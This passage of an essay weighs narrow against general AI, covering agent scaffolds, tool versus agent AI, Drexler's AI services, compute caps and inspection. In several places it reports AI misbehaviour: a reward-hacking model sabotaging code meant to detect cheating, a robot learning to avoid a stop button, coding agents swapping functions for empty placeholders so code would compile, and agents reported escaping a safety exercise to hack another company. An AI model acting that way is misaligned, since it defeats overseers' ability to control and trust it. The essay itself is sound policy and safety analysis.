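Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on coding tasks, and its behavior elsewhere got worse. When they asked it to help write code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of trials. The effect mostly disappeared when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable for those tasks, much as training on insecure code did no such harm when the code was requested for a security class.

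These results are a problem for N2. A company might fine-tune a general model for one job, test it carefully on that job, and miss a change in how it responds to everything else. Bad training data would make AlphaFold predict the wrong structures, but it has no behavior on other subjects to go wrong. Using a general model for only one job offers some of the same protection, since patients who ask a medical chatbot about their symptoms will not see its views on world government. But someone who later gives the model another job may encounter a problem that nobody has tested for.

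A bad disposition is different from agency. When a model writes that AI should rule over people, it has only answered a question. The main tests by Betley's and Turner's teams measured single replies, so they do not show that the models would pursue that aim over many steps. The sabotage in Anthropic's experiment is more worrying because that model was using tools to work on a task. How much harm a bad disposition can do depends heavily on the scaffold.

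### What a developer has to add

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) treats OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, as a turning point because it could act for a user as well as write. Operator typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser much as a person would. Once a model is good enough at long tasks, the scaffold accounts for most of the difference between an agent like this and a chatbot.

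Suppose a museum has a catalogue of 40,000 entries, many of them duplicates. A curator asks a general model how to find the duplicates, and it describes a method and stops. The museum could give the whole job to the same model by adding these components:

| Component | What it does | At the museum |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | State the goal and its limits at the start of every call to the model | Merge duplicates, but never delete a photograph |
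| Loop | Calls the model again after each action | Continues until every entry has had a check |
| Tools | Turn certain outputs into actions | Search the catalogue, run a program, edit an entry |
| Context | Holds the recent text that the model can use | The latest commands and their results |
| Memory | Stores notes in files outside the model | A list of finished batches and difficult cases |
| Permissions | Block some actions or hold them for approval | Edits affect only a copy until the curator approves them |
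| Tests | Look for errors and report them to the model | Count the photographs before and after each batch |
| Scheduler | Restarts the work at set times or after a failure | Resumes every morning |

On the first day, the model writes a plan, which the scaffold saves in a file. The model then writes a short program to find likely duplicates and tries it on 1,000 entries. The program wrongly matches two different prints made from the same plate, so the model changes the matching rule. By evening the context is almost full. The model summarizes its progress, and the scaffold saves the summary and clears the context.

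The next morning, the scaffold gives the model the instructions, the plan and the summary, and the model starts on the second batch. On the fourth day, a test shows that three photographs are missing, and the model traces the mistake and restores them. The curator reviews the difficult cases and approves the new catalogue. Nobody has changed the model's parameters since the curator's first question.

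A programmer can write a basic version of this loop in a few dozen lines of code, but the model has to be good enough to use it. An early language model in the same scaffold would soon have repeated itself or lost track of the task. Newer models do better in large part because of reinforcement learning on long tasks. That training is expensive, but developers of the leading general models have already done it, so a hospital that wants a model only to answer questions may get one that has also been trained to act.

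Even a model without such training could become part of an agent. Bengio and colleagues point out that a user could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve a goal, and have other software carry out the answers. They propose using a second copy of Scientist AI to block harmful requests, but add that technical measures will not be enough without laws and international agreements.

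So scaffolds support D3 more than pretraining does. A general model is not automatically an agent, but someone with access to it can often turn it into one with little work.

### Can a model with fixed parameters carry out a plan?

*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an entry for a prize on the future of AI, proposes keeping a model's parameters fixed after deployment as a simple safeguard. Developers normally do this, and it prevents the model from forming new memories. The post argues that the model therefore cannot carry out a plan with several stages, because "it doesn't know which steps it already completed", or form a strategy to stop people from switching it off.

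The museum's agent is a counterexample, because its memory is in the context and the files. Let θ be the model's fixed parameters and cₜ the text it receives at step t. The model produces an action aₜ, and the scaffold adds that action and its result, oₜ, to the text for the next step:

aₜ = f(cₜ; θ)

cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + aₜ + oₜ

The plus signs mean that the scaffold joins the pieces of text. θ is the same at every step, but c keeps changing. If the notes show that the first three batches are finished, the model can begin the fourth.

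A model can carry out some plans without notes, because its surroundings show how much it has done. For example, a driving model with fixed parameters can follow a 20-turn route, since the car's position shows which turns it has made.

The post is right that memory matters, because a long plan is much harder if nothing carries over from one call to the next. Bengio and colleagues want each question to Scientist AI to go to a fresh copy that has no record of earlier questions. They note that feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next question would turn it into an agent. But this safeguard depends on how the operator runs the system, and freezing the model's parameters does not provide it. The operator would also have to watch for accidental memory, since a model that can edit a shared document and read it later can leave notes for itself.

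Fixed parameters restrict how much a system can learn. The main danger the post describes is a machine that keeps gaining skills without limit. Notes can help a model use and combine what it already knows, but they are a poor substitute for training in an unfamiliar field. This limits self-improvement, at least until someone gives the agent access to the software for training its successor.

### Does a system need a model of itself to be dangerous?

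Von Wendt argues that because AlphaFold needs no model of a world that includes itself, it will not try to preserve itself or gain power as a step toward some other goal. He makes an exception for specialised systems that people train to behave this way, such as weapons.

He is probably right about AlphaFold, but AlphaFold is also safe because it outputs only structures and pursues no goal over time, so it is hard to tell how much its lack of a self-model contributes. A driverless car does need a limited model of itself, including its location, its width and how quickly it can stop. That doesn't make the car seek power, so a self-model of this kind is not enough to make a system dangerous.

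A system can avoid being stopped without having a self-model. Suppose developers reward a warehouse robot for every box it delivers, and a worker in one corridor often presses its stop button. The robot will earn less on routes through that corridor, so it could learn by trial and error to go another way. It would not need to represent itself or the idea of being switched off to do this.

A habit like this is crude, and engineers could fix it by moving the button or changing the reward. A skilled attempt to resist control would require much more knowledge, because the system would have to represent who might switch it off, how they would notice a problem, and where its software runs. Von Wendt's argument is more convincing about this kind of planning.

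Broad pretraining supplies much of that knowledge. A general model's training data includes descriptions of neural networks, data centres and safety tests, and its instructions often state that it is an AI with certain tools. Fine-tuning it to read scans would probably leave most of this knowledge in place, just as MedGemma kept most of its other abilities. Von Wendt's argument therefore applies to AlphaFold, Aurora and a small driving model trained from scratch on a teacher's outputs, but not to a narrow product built on a general model. The safety of such a product depends much more on the memory, tools and permissions its operator provides.

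## Do the largest benefits of AI require autonomous action?

Critics of narrow AI can reject N1, the claim that narrow AI can deliver most of the benefits of AI, without relying on the displacement objection. They can accept that a company may build a safe single-purpose tool from a general model, but argue that the greatest benefits come from work that AI finishes by itself, and that a tool that only gives advice leaves too much for people to do. Unlike the displacement objection, which concerns breadth of training, this challenge concerns agency. It is also harder to answer, because it would apply even if task-specific systems beat foundation models at every task.

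Narrow AI can be autonomous, as a robotaxi is, so N1 can hold even if some benefits require a system to act without approval. It fails only if most of them require a general agent.

### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky (2012) made an influential early case for AI that does not act. He was then co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was explaining why it did not recommend donating to the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). One reason was that the institute seemed to assume a very advanced AI would be an agent.

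Karnofsky modeled his tool on Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one, and lets the driver ask for another. A tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action A would most increase some quantity P, given data D. The tool then shows A to the user, along with its likely effects and some alternatives, whereas the agent carries A out. Karnofsky thought programmers could usually write the calculation without the instruction to act, even for an AGI. His tool could therefore be as broad as any general model.

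Some people objected that a tool would need to collect data, which is itself a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that the tool could treat its data as fixed and recommend what to collect next. He added that people could stop reviewing a step once they found that it worked as intended.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied later that year. He pointed out that most software acts without human approval, as when a computer reallocates memory or a car applies stability control. Designers involve a person only when that person's advice is worth the trouble of getting it. He also doubted that people could judge the plans of a system much more intelligent than they are. If it recommended a DNA sequence and predicted that the resulting protein would cure cancer, they might be unable to confirm even that the protein would fold into the right shape.

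AlphaFold has since made that check much easier, and a laboratory could test the protein in cells before anyone gave it to a patient. Other plans are harder to check. A reader of *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum discussion of the proposal, imagined a scenario in which a user asks for peace on earth and presses Enter to approve the plan, and two years later only crickets are left.

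Approval prevents a disaster only if the person can recognise a bad plan. This is a reason to doubt that tools are safe, but it doesn't show that agents are more useful, because an agent would carry out the same plan without asking.

### What human approval costs

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents are more useful. Its economic argument is that people want results more than advice. A traveller, for example, wants to reach the destination and would happily skip the directions and the driving. A company whose AI acts by itself will also tend to beat a rival whose AI waits for a person to approve each decision.

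Keeping a person involved may even make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where human players team up with chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. By around 2007, according to Gwern, the human partners' mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. However, chess is an unusually favourable case for removing people because the rules define winning. A hospital or a government also needs people to decide what its goals should be.

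The cost in speed follows from *Amdahl's law*, a formula from computer engineering. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes S times faster:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a job takes 100 hours. AI does 90 percent of it 100 times faster, and a person still does the rest. The AI's part falls from 90 hours to 0.9, but the person's part still takes 10, so the job takes 10.9 hours and is about 9.2 times faster. Making the AI ten times faster again would save less than an hour, and even an infinitely fast AI could not make the job more than 10 times faster. Halving the person's 10 hours would make the job about 17 times faster. As AI improves, companies therefore have more to gain from cutting human time than from buying faster AI.

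Those 10 hours do not include any time spent checking the AI. Suppose its part of the job consists of 600 steps:

| Review of the AI's work | Time added | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 hours | 10.9 hours | 9.2 times |
| The final result only | 1 hour | 11.9 hours | 8.4 times |
| 30 checkpoints, 4 minutes each | 2 hours | 12.9 hours | 7.8 times |
| Every step, 1 minute each | 10 hours | 20.9 hours | 4.8 times |
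| Every step, 1 minute each after a 5-minute wait | 60 hours | 70.9 hours | 1.4 times |

Having a person approve every step can use up nearly all of the gain, especially if the AI has to wait for a busy reviewer, while reviewing the work at checkpoints keeps most of it. Step-by-step approval may not be the safest option either, since someone approving 600 steps in a row will probably stop reading them carefully. Gwern saw signs of this in the US drone programme, where pressure to keep up was leading human overseers to approve decisions with little scrutiny.

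Amdahl's law also applies to agents, because the steps that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster the whole process can become. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, six of them in clinical trials. An agent that did all the other work instantly would make development only about 1.7 times faster. If people spent three months reviewing that work, development would still be 1.6 times faster. When most of the delay comes from clinical trials, cell growth or construction, removing human approval makes the process only slightly faster.

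### Do agents learn better?

Gwern also argues that agents will become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. Suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest of 1,024 concentrations at which a drug kills a bacterium, and already knows that the highest one works. If the chemist has to fix the list of tests in advance, they need 1,023 tests to be sure of the answer. If each test can depend on the last result, the chemist can start in the middle, rule out half the remaining possibilities each time, and finish in ten tests.

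The essay also gives what it calls a trivial proof that the best agent should perform at least as well as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to only report an answer. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also concerns only how well the agent meets its objective. If the objective is wrong, having more ways to pursue it may make the outcome worse.

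Many of the essay's examples of useful "actions" take place inside a computer. An attention mechanism lets a network give more weight to the most relevant parts of its input, and a training program can select which examples to study next. Developers can use both to build a tool that never acts on the world. They can also train a system by letting it act, then give it a single job. AlphaGo learned this way from games, and Waymo's driving model did so in a simulator.

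The learning argument is stronger in experimental science, where the necessary data may not exist until someone runs an experiment. But the chemist's AI could recommend each of its ten tests and wait for approval, as Karnofsky suggested, which would add a few minutes to each test. Approval becomes a serious obstacle only when an automated laboratory runs thousands of quick experiments. Even then, the laboratory could let its AI choose freely among approved chemicals and equipment, which would be autonomy within one domain.

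### Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that society could get everything it wanted from AGI without building a general agent. Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, was then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He reasoned that people value AI for the services it provides, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient, and that no single service needs every possible ability. If one of the services is developing new services, the collection can keep expanding until it covers any task an AGI could do.

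He called this model *comprehensive AI services*. It includes agents, but their jobs are stable and limited. By the definitions used here, each product could be narrow even though the whole collection would be extremely general.

Drexler also answered the argument about speed by distinguishing three ways for people to be involved in research. Participation means doing some of the work, which can delay it. Guidance means setting goals and judging results, and monitoring means watching for signs of danger so that someone can intervene. Guidance and monitoring can happen alongside the work, so they need not slow it down. He limited this argument to basic AI research, such as the search for better training methods, and expected products that act on the world to raise different problems.

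He separated tactical decisions about the world from strategic ones. A missile defence system may have only seconds to respond, so competition will push people to give AI direct control. Strategic decisions usually allow more time. If an AI can make an excellent decision, it can also suggest several excellent options and let a person choose. The person can also approve rules for emergencies in advance. US nuclear strategy, for example, provides for a very rapid response, but planners revised it over decades.

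An adviser might still manipulate the person making the choice. Drexler traced this danger to what developers optimise. Let q be the probability that a client follows a piece of advice and v the benefit if the client does, with no benefit otherwise. An adviser built to produce results would maximise

q × v

Suppose an adviser's score is the benefit of the treatment it describes multiplied by the chance that the patient accepts it. An honest description of the best treatment, with a benefit of 10 and a 50 percent chance of acceptance, scores 5. A misleading description of a slightly worse treatment, with a benefit of 8 and a 90 percent chance of acceptance, scores 7.2. An adviser that maximises this score would therefore mislead the patient. Drexler proposed judging advice by its benefit alone, assuming that the client follows it. The honest description then scores 10 and the misleading one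 8, and the adviser gains nothing by being persuasive. He warned that competition could still favour manipulative advisers, since companies often succeed by selling whatever customers find appealing.

He also conceded that he saw no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that people would probably build AGI unless someone actively prevented it, since a world with such good AI services would also have the means to make it. About four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable than a group of systems with limited tasks. But he admitted that large language models had made general agents easier to build than he had expected, and he thought developers would probably build them.

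### What agents can deliver

In May 2026, AI agents translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that the original program had 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers have to manage memory by hand. Memory mistakes kept causing crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many of those mistakes before the program runs.

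Sumner first talked with Claude, Anthropic's model, for about three hours about how to translate common patterns, and tried the method on three files. Copies of Claude then worked through the other files in loops. In each loop, one copy wrote code, two looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 copies ran at once.

Sumner merged the Rust version once it passed the whole test suite on all six platforms. He puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) later found the Rust version inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and inferred that it was running on millions of devices. Sumner has an interest in a good result, since Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, but other people can inspect and run the Rust version.

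At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, so nobody could have approved each step. Sumner's role was closer to Drexler's guidance and monitoring. He read the agents' output, and when something went wrong he usually changed the instructions for the whole loop instead of fixing the code himself. He had to do this several times. Two minutes into the main run, agents began using commands that disrupted one another's work. Later, some got code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders.

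The port therefore supports Gwern's view that step-by-step approval would cost too much, and Drexler's view that people can supervise fast work without approving every step. The job was also unusually well defined, because the old program showed what the new one should do and its tests included more than a million checks.

Research is a harder test because nobody knows the answer beforehand. Anthropic has tested whether Claude can choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026. Anthropic ran the experiment itself, and because it tested only single decisions, it does not show that Claude could run a whole project.

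Some of the clearest benefits of AI have come from systems that only make predictions. AlphaFold predicts protein structures that biologists can use in their research. GraphCast and GenCast beat physics-based weather forecasts. If a storm is three days away, it hardly matters that a person might need ten minutes to read the warning and decide what to do.

### Which benefits need an agent?

The benefits people hope for fall into three rough groups:

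| What the AI has to do | Examples | What people lose if a person makes the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Predict or design something | Protein structures, weather warnings, reading scans, ranking possible drugs | Usually little, because people have hours or days to decide |
| Act within one domain | Driving, stability control, missile defence | Most of the benefit, because the system has to respond in seconds or free people from the task |
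| Pursue open-ended goals | Running a company or a whole research programme with little supervision | Possibly a lot, depending on how much guidance the work needs |

Only the last group counts against N1.

Large software projects are harder to classify. Like driving, the port of Bun stayed within one domain and had a fixed goal. But Sumner used a general model that could edit files and run programs, and developers could give the same model almost any other job on a computer.

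Drexler argued that nobody would sensibly treat curing cancer as one task, though it may look like a job for a general agent because it involves everything from chemistry to hospital management. Biomedical research already consists of many jobs, including modelling cells, planning experiments, comparing proposals and running trials, and different AI systems could help with each. People would keep control of funding and experiments on patients, as laws and institutions usually require. An AI that has to propose each trial to an ethics committee also has fewer opportunities to do what critics of general agents fear, such as kidnapping test subjects.

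The weak point in Drexler's plan is coordination. People have to notice when a result in one laboratory changes what another should do next, and they may become the bottleneck as the separate systems get faster. A general agent could read everything and redirect the whole programme overnight. How much this would help depends on how often the work is held up by decisions rather than by the time it takes for cells to grow or patients to recover. If the delays are mostly biological, Drexler's plan would lose very little by not using a general agent.

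Tools also help less where experts are scarce. An AI that advises doctors is of little use in a village without one, whereas an autonomous system could diagnose and treat patients there. That would be a strong case for autonomy, but the system would need autonomy only within medicine.

The strongest case for general agents may be economic. Yampolskiy's figure of $10 trillion a year was for a system that could replace human labour across the economy, which a collection of advisory tools could not do. But much of that sum would be wages that employers no longer had to pay, so it includes a transfer from workers to companies as well as a gain to society. Someone who cares mainly about medicine, safer transport and scientific knowledge could accept N1 even if it meant giving up much of that sum, but someone who hopes AI will free most people from the need to work probably could not.

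### Is slower progress an acceptable price?

Aguirre accepts that people would wait longer for some cures if they decided against building AGI, but argues in *Keep the Future Human* that even the best medical advances would be of little use if instability caused by AI led to global conflict or the collapse of society. Much like Drexler, he also expects to recover some of the lost generality by combining limited components, including ordinary software, into larger systems that people can monitor.

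The opposing argument is that delay costs lives. Suppose general agents would bring forward by five years the cure for a disease that kills 600,000 people a year. Waiting would then cost 3 million lives. A simple way to weigh this against the danger is to find the added risk r at which rushing and waiting would cost the same number of lives on average:

r = deaths caused by waiting / world population

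With about 8 billion people in the world, 3 million deaths give an r of about 0.04 percent. If building the agents now would raise the chance of killing everyone by more than that, waiting would save more lives on average. In a far more extreme case, where agents would prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, a five-year delay would result in 300 million more deaths, and r would be nearly 4 percent.

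This calculation leaves out future generations, and including them would make the acceptable risk much smaller. It also counts all five years as a benefit of agents, although good tools might bring the cure forward by three or four years. People who think AI has a substantial chance of causing human extinction should therefore favour waiting, even if they expect enormous benefits from agents. Those who think the risk is tiny should find delay hard to accept. The two groups disagree mainly about the risk, and less about the value of a cure for cancer.

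Waiting reduces the risk only if other people wait too. Gwern argued that anyone who does without agents is at a disadvantage in economic and military competition, and that some people will choose agents whatever others decide. In the forum discussion of Karnofsky's proposal, one reader compared a plan to build only tools to asking physicists, before the atomic bomb, to work on something less destructive. Another pointed out that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had built some even worse weapons, such as cobalt bombs.

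Karnofsky, by contrast, argued that if greedy or reckless people might race to release dangerous agents to gain power, the sensible response would be security measures to stop them. Aguirre doubts that winning such a race would help the winner, because an AI that nobody can control would take power for itself rather than give it to the winner.

The argument about competitors shows that people may build general agents, not that society needs them to get most of the benefits of AI. Several of Gwern's best examples come from finance and war, where much of the value of speed comes from being faster than somebody else. If every trading firm agreed to slow its software by a tenth of a second, the public would lose very little, but the first firm to break the agreement could make a fortune. N1 could therefore be true even if companies kept building general agents.

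The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic thinks it would be good for the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI. The company wants outsiders to be able to verify any such pause, since a developer that stopped alone could fall behind.

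## Would a ban on general agents also remove the models that narrow tools depend on?

A pause like the one Anthropic describes would apply to the most advanced general models, but companies also use general models to make narrow tools. If Waymo needs a model like Gemini to train its cars, somebody has to keep building models like Gemini, and whoever has one can put it in a scaffold and run it as an agent. In practical terms, the displacement objection is that a government might be unable to ban general agents without also losing good narrow tools.

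How serious this problem is depends on what the government limits. It could limit broad training, autonomy, or only the combination of high capability, generality and autonomy:

| Rule | Robotaxi trained with Gemini | Clinical assistant built on a general model | Weather model such as Aurora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on broad training | Existing cars keep running, but Waymo cannot use newer general models to improve them | Loses the most, because the product is itself a broadly trained model | No effect |
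| Limit on autonomy | Waymo has to stop, or have a person supervise each car | No effect while doctors make the decisions | No effect |
| Limit on the combination | Stays legal, because it only drives | Stays legal as a product, but the model inside it may not | No effect |

A limit on autonomy alone would be poorly suited to preventing general agents, because it would ban driverless taxis but allow the general model in the data centre. A limit on broad training would cover that model, but it would also remove the clinical assistant that depends on it. The third rule is closest to what most advocates of narrow AI want, and Aguirre has worked out a detailed version, backed by limits on computing.

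### Aguirre's limits on computing

Aguirre proposes that governments ban any AI that took more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train or that runs at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Developers would also have to report any model above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. An international agency could later raise or lower the caps.

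Aguirre estimates that about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. They would reach the reporting threshold in 116 days and the cap in almost 32 years. A company with 100,000 H100s could reach the cap in 116 days if they all ran constantly at full speed, or in about 290 days at 40 percent of full speed. In March 2025, he wrote that nobody had yet trained a system with enough computing to reach the cap, which may no longer be true.

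Weather models are trained with far less compute than the cap allows. Even if each of Aurora's 32 GPUs had matched an H100 at full speed throughout its two and a half weeks of pretraining, the total would have been about 5 × 10²² FLOP, or one twenty-thousandth of the cap.

The robotaxi is a harder case, because Aguirre counts the computing behind a model's teachers as well as its own. A distilled model's total includes the training of the larger model that taught it, and of any model that generated its training data. Here is how that might work for a driving model, with invented figures:

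| Step | Computing |
|---|---|
| Pretraining the general model | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Further training on driving data | 0.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Pretraining a world model for the simulator | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Training the small student that runs in the car | 0.01 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Total | 10.51 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Each model is under the cap by itself, but the car's software is over it. Aguirre has a good reason to count this way, because otherwise a company could train an illegal teacher model in a country with no limits and sell its student models everywhere else. The drawback is that a small model that can only drive might be illegal because of how its maker trained it.

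But Aguirre does not want to abolish general teachers. He says that self-driving cars need extensive knowledge of the world to be reliable enough. He expects that a developer with a fixed computing budget might use half of it to train a general model and half to make that model extremely good at a narrow range of tasks. Waymo could therefore keep using general models, but would have to use fewer or smaller ones.

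The cap on running speed would matter much less for narrow tools. It allows the equivalent of 100,000 H100s for one series of outputs, far more than driving a car or answering a doctor's question requires. It could, however, restrict a very large team of agents working together.

### The tiers and the liability rules

For systems below the caps, Aguirre's rules depend on how many of his three properties a system has to a high degree. Several tiers require a *safety case*, a documented argument that the risk of serious harm is acceptably low.

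| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirements | No requirements |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | No requirements | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Guarantees on control, security and misuse, and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
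| RT-4 | Over either computing cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

AlphaFold would be in RT-1, since it is highly capable but neither general nor autonomous, and a weather model probably would be too. A robotaxi would be in RT-1 or RT-2, depending on whether it drives as well as a human expert. Aguirre makes exceptions for dangerous subjects, and would put an expert AI for virology in a higher tier even if it were narrow and never acted by itself.

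New regulations take years, so he would change liability law first. Makers of systems with all three properties would face *strict liability*, which means paying for harm even if nobody can show they were careless. Every company involved in making the system would share that liability, and executives could face criminal penalties in the worst cases. A developer could return to the ordinary rules by showing its system is weak, narrow, passive or safe, or that it used less than a tenth of the computing the caps allow.

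Whether a ban would spare the clinical assistant depends on what "passive" means. Aguirre explicitly wants to allow capable, general systems that only answer questions. But he counts a system as passive only if it has very little ability to act by itself "even under modest modification". His test for strong autonomy also covers systems that people can easily adapt to multi-step tasks. In 2025, he gave GPT-4 as an example of a model without strong autonomy, but the leading models of late 2026 can do long tasks once someone puts them in a simple scaffold.

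By this definition, the model inside the clinical assistant is probably not passive, even if the hospital gives it no tools. If it also matches human experts across many fields, it belongs in RT-3, and its maker would have to provide guarantees that nobody yet knows how to give. The exemption for passive systems would then cover few of the best general models.

Aguirre partly anticipates this. He warns that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous, and suggests training models to plan badly or to avoid questions about what to do. Such a model might still be useful for training a car's driving model. Waymo wanted Gemini's knowledge of things like burning vehicles, which comes mostly from broad pretraining, and had no obvious need for skill at week-long software projects. A developer could leave out the reinforcement learning on long tasks,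 although somebody else with a copy of the model could add it later.

### Where other proposals draw the line

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years. The blogger starship006 (2024) lists its four safety conditions: no AI may improve other AIs, be able to break out of its environment, be "unbounded", or reach a superhuman level at general tasks. The blogger considers these conditions fairly burdensome.

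ControlAI founder Andrea Miotti explains in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* that, under the third condition, developers should be able to say before release what a system will not be able to do. This is easy for AlphaFold, which outputs only protein structures. Miotti thinks a general model could also qualify, for example if its developer could show that it had learned no chemistry.

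The condition against AIs improving AIs could cause more trouble for narrow tools. ControlAI's policy brief says that AI systems should not improve or develop other AI systems, particularly ones that people did not write directly. Read literally, this would forbid a large driving model from teaching a small one. Miotti's example of what to prevent is GPT-4 helping considerably to develop GPT-5, and he would leave borderline cases to the courts. The plan limits the condition to "found systems", which developers produce by mathematical optimisation instead of writing the code, but a commenter pointed out that this seems to include nearly all useful AI. It also includes both the teacher and the student in distillation. ControlAI could solve much of the problem by exempting students that are clearly narrower than their teachers.

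The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, asks for much less. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, over 50,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* also praises the potential of AI tools. The statement sets no limit on computing, so companies could go on using general models as teachers, though it does not specify how close to superintelligence those models may come.

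In September 2026, US senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would go further, combining a permanent ban on superintelligence with a pause on advanced AI development, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The pause could stop work on new teacher models, depending on how the bill defines "advanced", but Sanders had not released the full text at the time. A draft treaty from MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would directly limit the size of training runs and prohibit research that leads toward superintelligence.

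The European Union's AI Act, which is already law, regulates general models without banning them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model probably counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Aguirre's 1,000 H100s could do that much computing in about 28 hours. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP may count as a systemic risk, which brings extra duties, as CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains.

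The computing threshold is only a first test. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu says specialised models, such as those for transcription or weather forecasting, do not count as general-purpose if they lack general abilities, even above 10²³ FLOP. A small driving model that outputs only a path should not count either, though its general teacher model would. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) points out that the guidelines do not define "significant generality", so the boundary is vague.

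The EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act mainly delayed many of the rules for high-risk uses until 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They did not change the core duties for general-purpose models, and penalties for breaching those duties have applied since 2 August 2026 (Your AI Reference, *EU AI Act omnibus political agreement*). The EU therefore avoids the problem of dependence by allowing both general models and the narrow tools that depend on them. Aguirre considers this a flaw because the Act does not treat AGI as an unacceptable risk or prevent anyone from developing it.

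### What could an inspector check?

Computing is the easiest thing to monitor, but we can learn little from it about whether a system is an agent. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) notes that one company makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, another makes nearly all of those chips, and satellites can photograph the data centres. Aguirre wants chips that stop working unless an authority keeps renewing their licence, and that can prove where they are. A chip that returns a signed message within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres, because light could not travel any further and back in that time.

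An inspector could not tell from any of this whether the chips were training a weather model or an agent. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that harmless and dangerous AI work are hard to tell apart.

Training data would help inspectors in some cases. Aguirre describes *attested training*, in which the hardware produces cryptographic proof of the code, data and computing that went into a model. An inspector could use this to confirm that a weather model was trained only on weather data. For a general model, the proof would confirm that the data were broad, which is already known, but would not show what the model had learned to do.

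Inspecting the finished parameters, or weights, has the same limitation. An inspector can check that a company is running the exact file that regulators approved, but cannot tell what the model can do from its billions of numbers. Tests may also miss abilities that a little further training would bring out.

Permissions and use are more informative but easier to change. An inspector could confirm in the morning that a hospital's software assistant cannot order drugs, and the hospital could add that permission in the afternoon. Anyone can see what a robotaxi does on a public road, but a company can run a copy of a model in its own data centre without outsiders knowing. A practical system would probably have to find large models through checks on computing, then continuously monitor how their owners run them.

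### A stored model can become an agent later

This makes a rule on how models are used look weak. A general model may be used only to answer doctors' questions today, but anyone who has its parameters can put it in a scaffold next year. Aguirre says regulators should assume that people will remove any safeguard they can from a widely available model. He also expects closed models to spread unless their security is extremely good.

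Access controls solve part of the problem. If the model's maker keeps the parameters and hospitals can only send the model questions, the maker can watch for forbidden uses and cut off customers. This cannot work for models that anyone can download, so *Keep the Future Human* calls for strong restrictions on public release. Access controls also do not restrain the maker. Axios reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to find answers for their assignment. A rule that covered only products sold to customers would not have applied to those agents.

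Distillation keeps the general model out of the product. Someone who stole a robotaxi would get only a small driving model, and if Waymo had trained that model from scratch, it would be a poor starting point for a general agent. Waymo would still need the general model as a teacher for the next version, but a few guarded copies could train the models for the whole fleet. Distillation helps less with the clinical assistant, because its student model has to remain fairly general.

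The remaining copies would need protection from thieves and from the developer's own staff. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper recommends regulating the companies that build the most advanced AI as whole entities, rather than focusing narrowly on each model's properties. It mentions monitoring for sabotage by insiders and protecting secret algorithms. Such rules suit a stored teacher model because the danger comes from what its owner might do with it.

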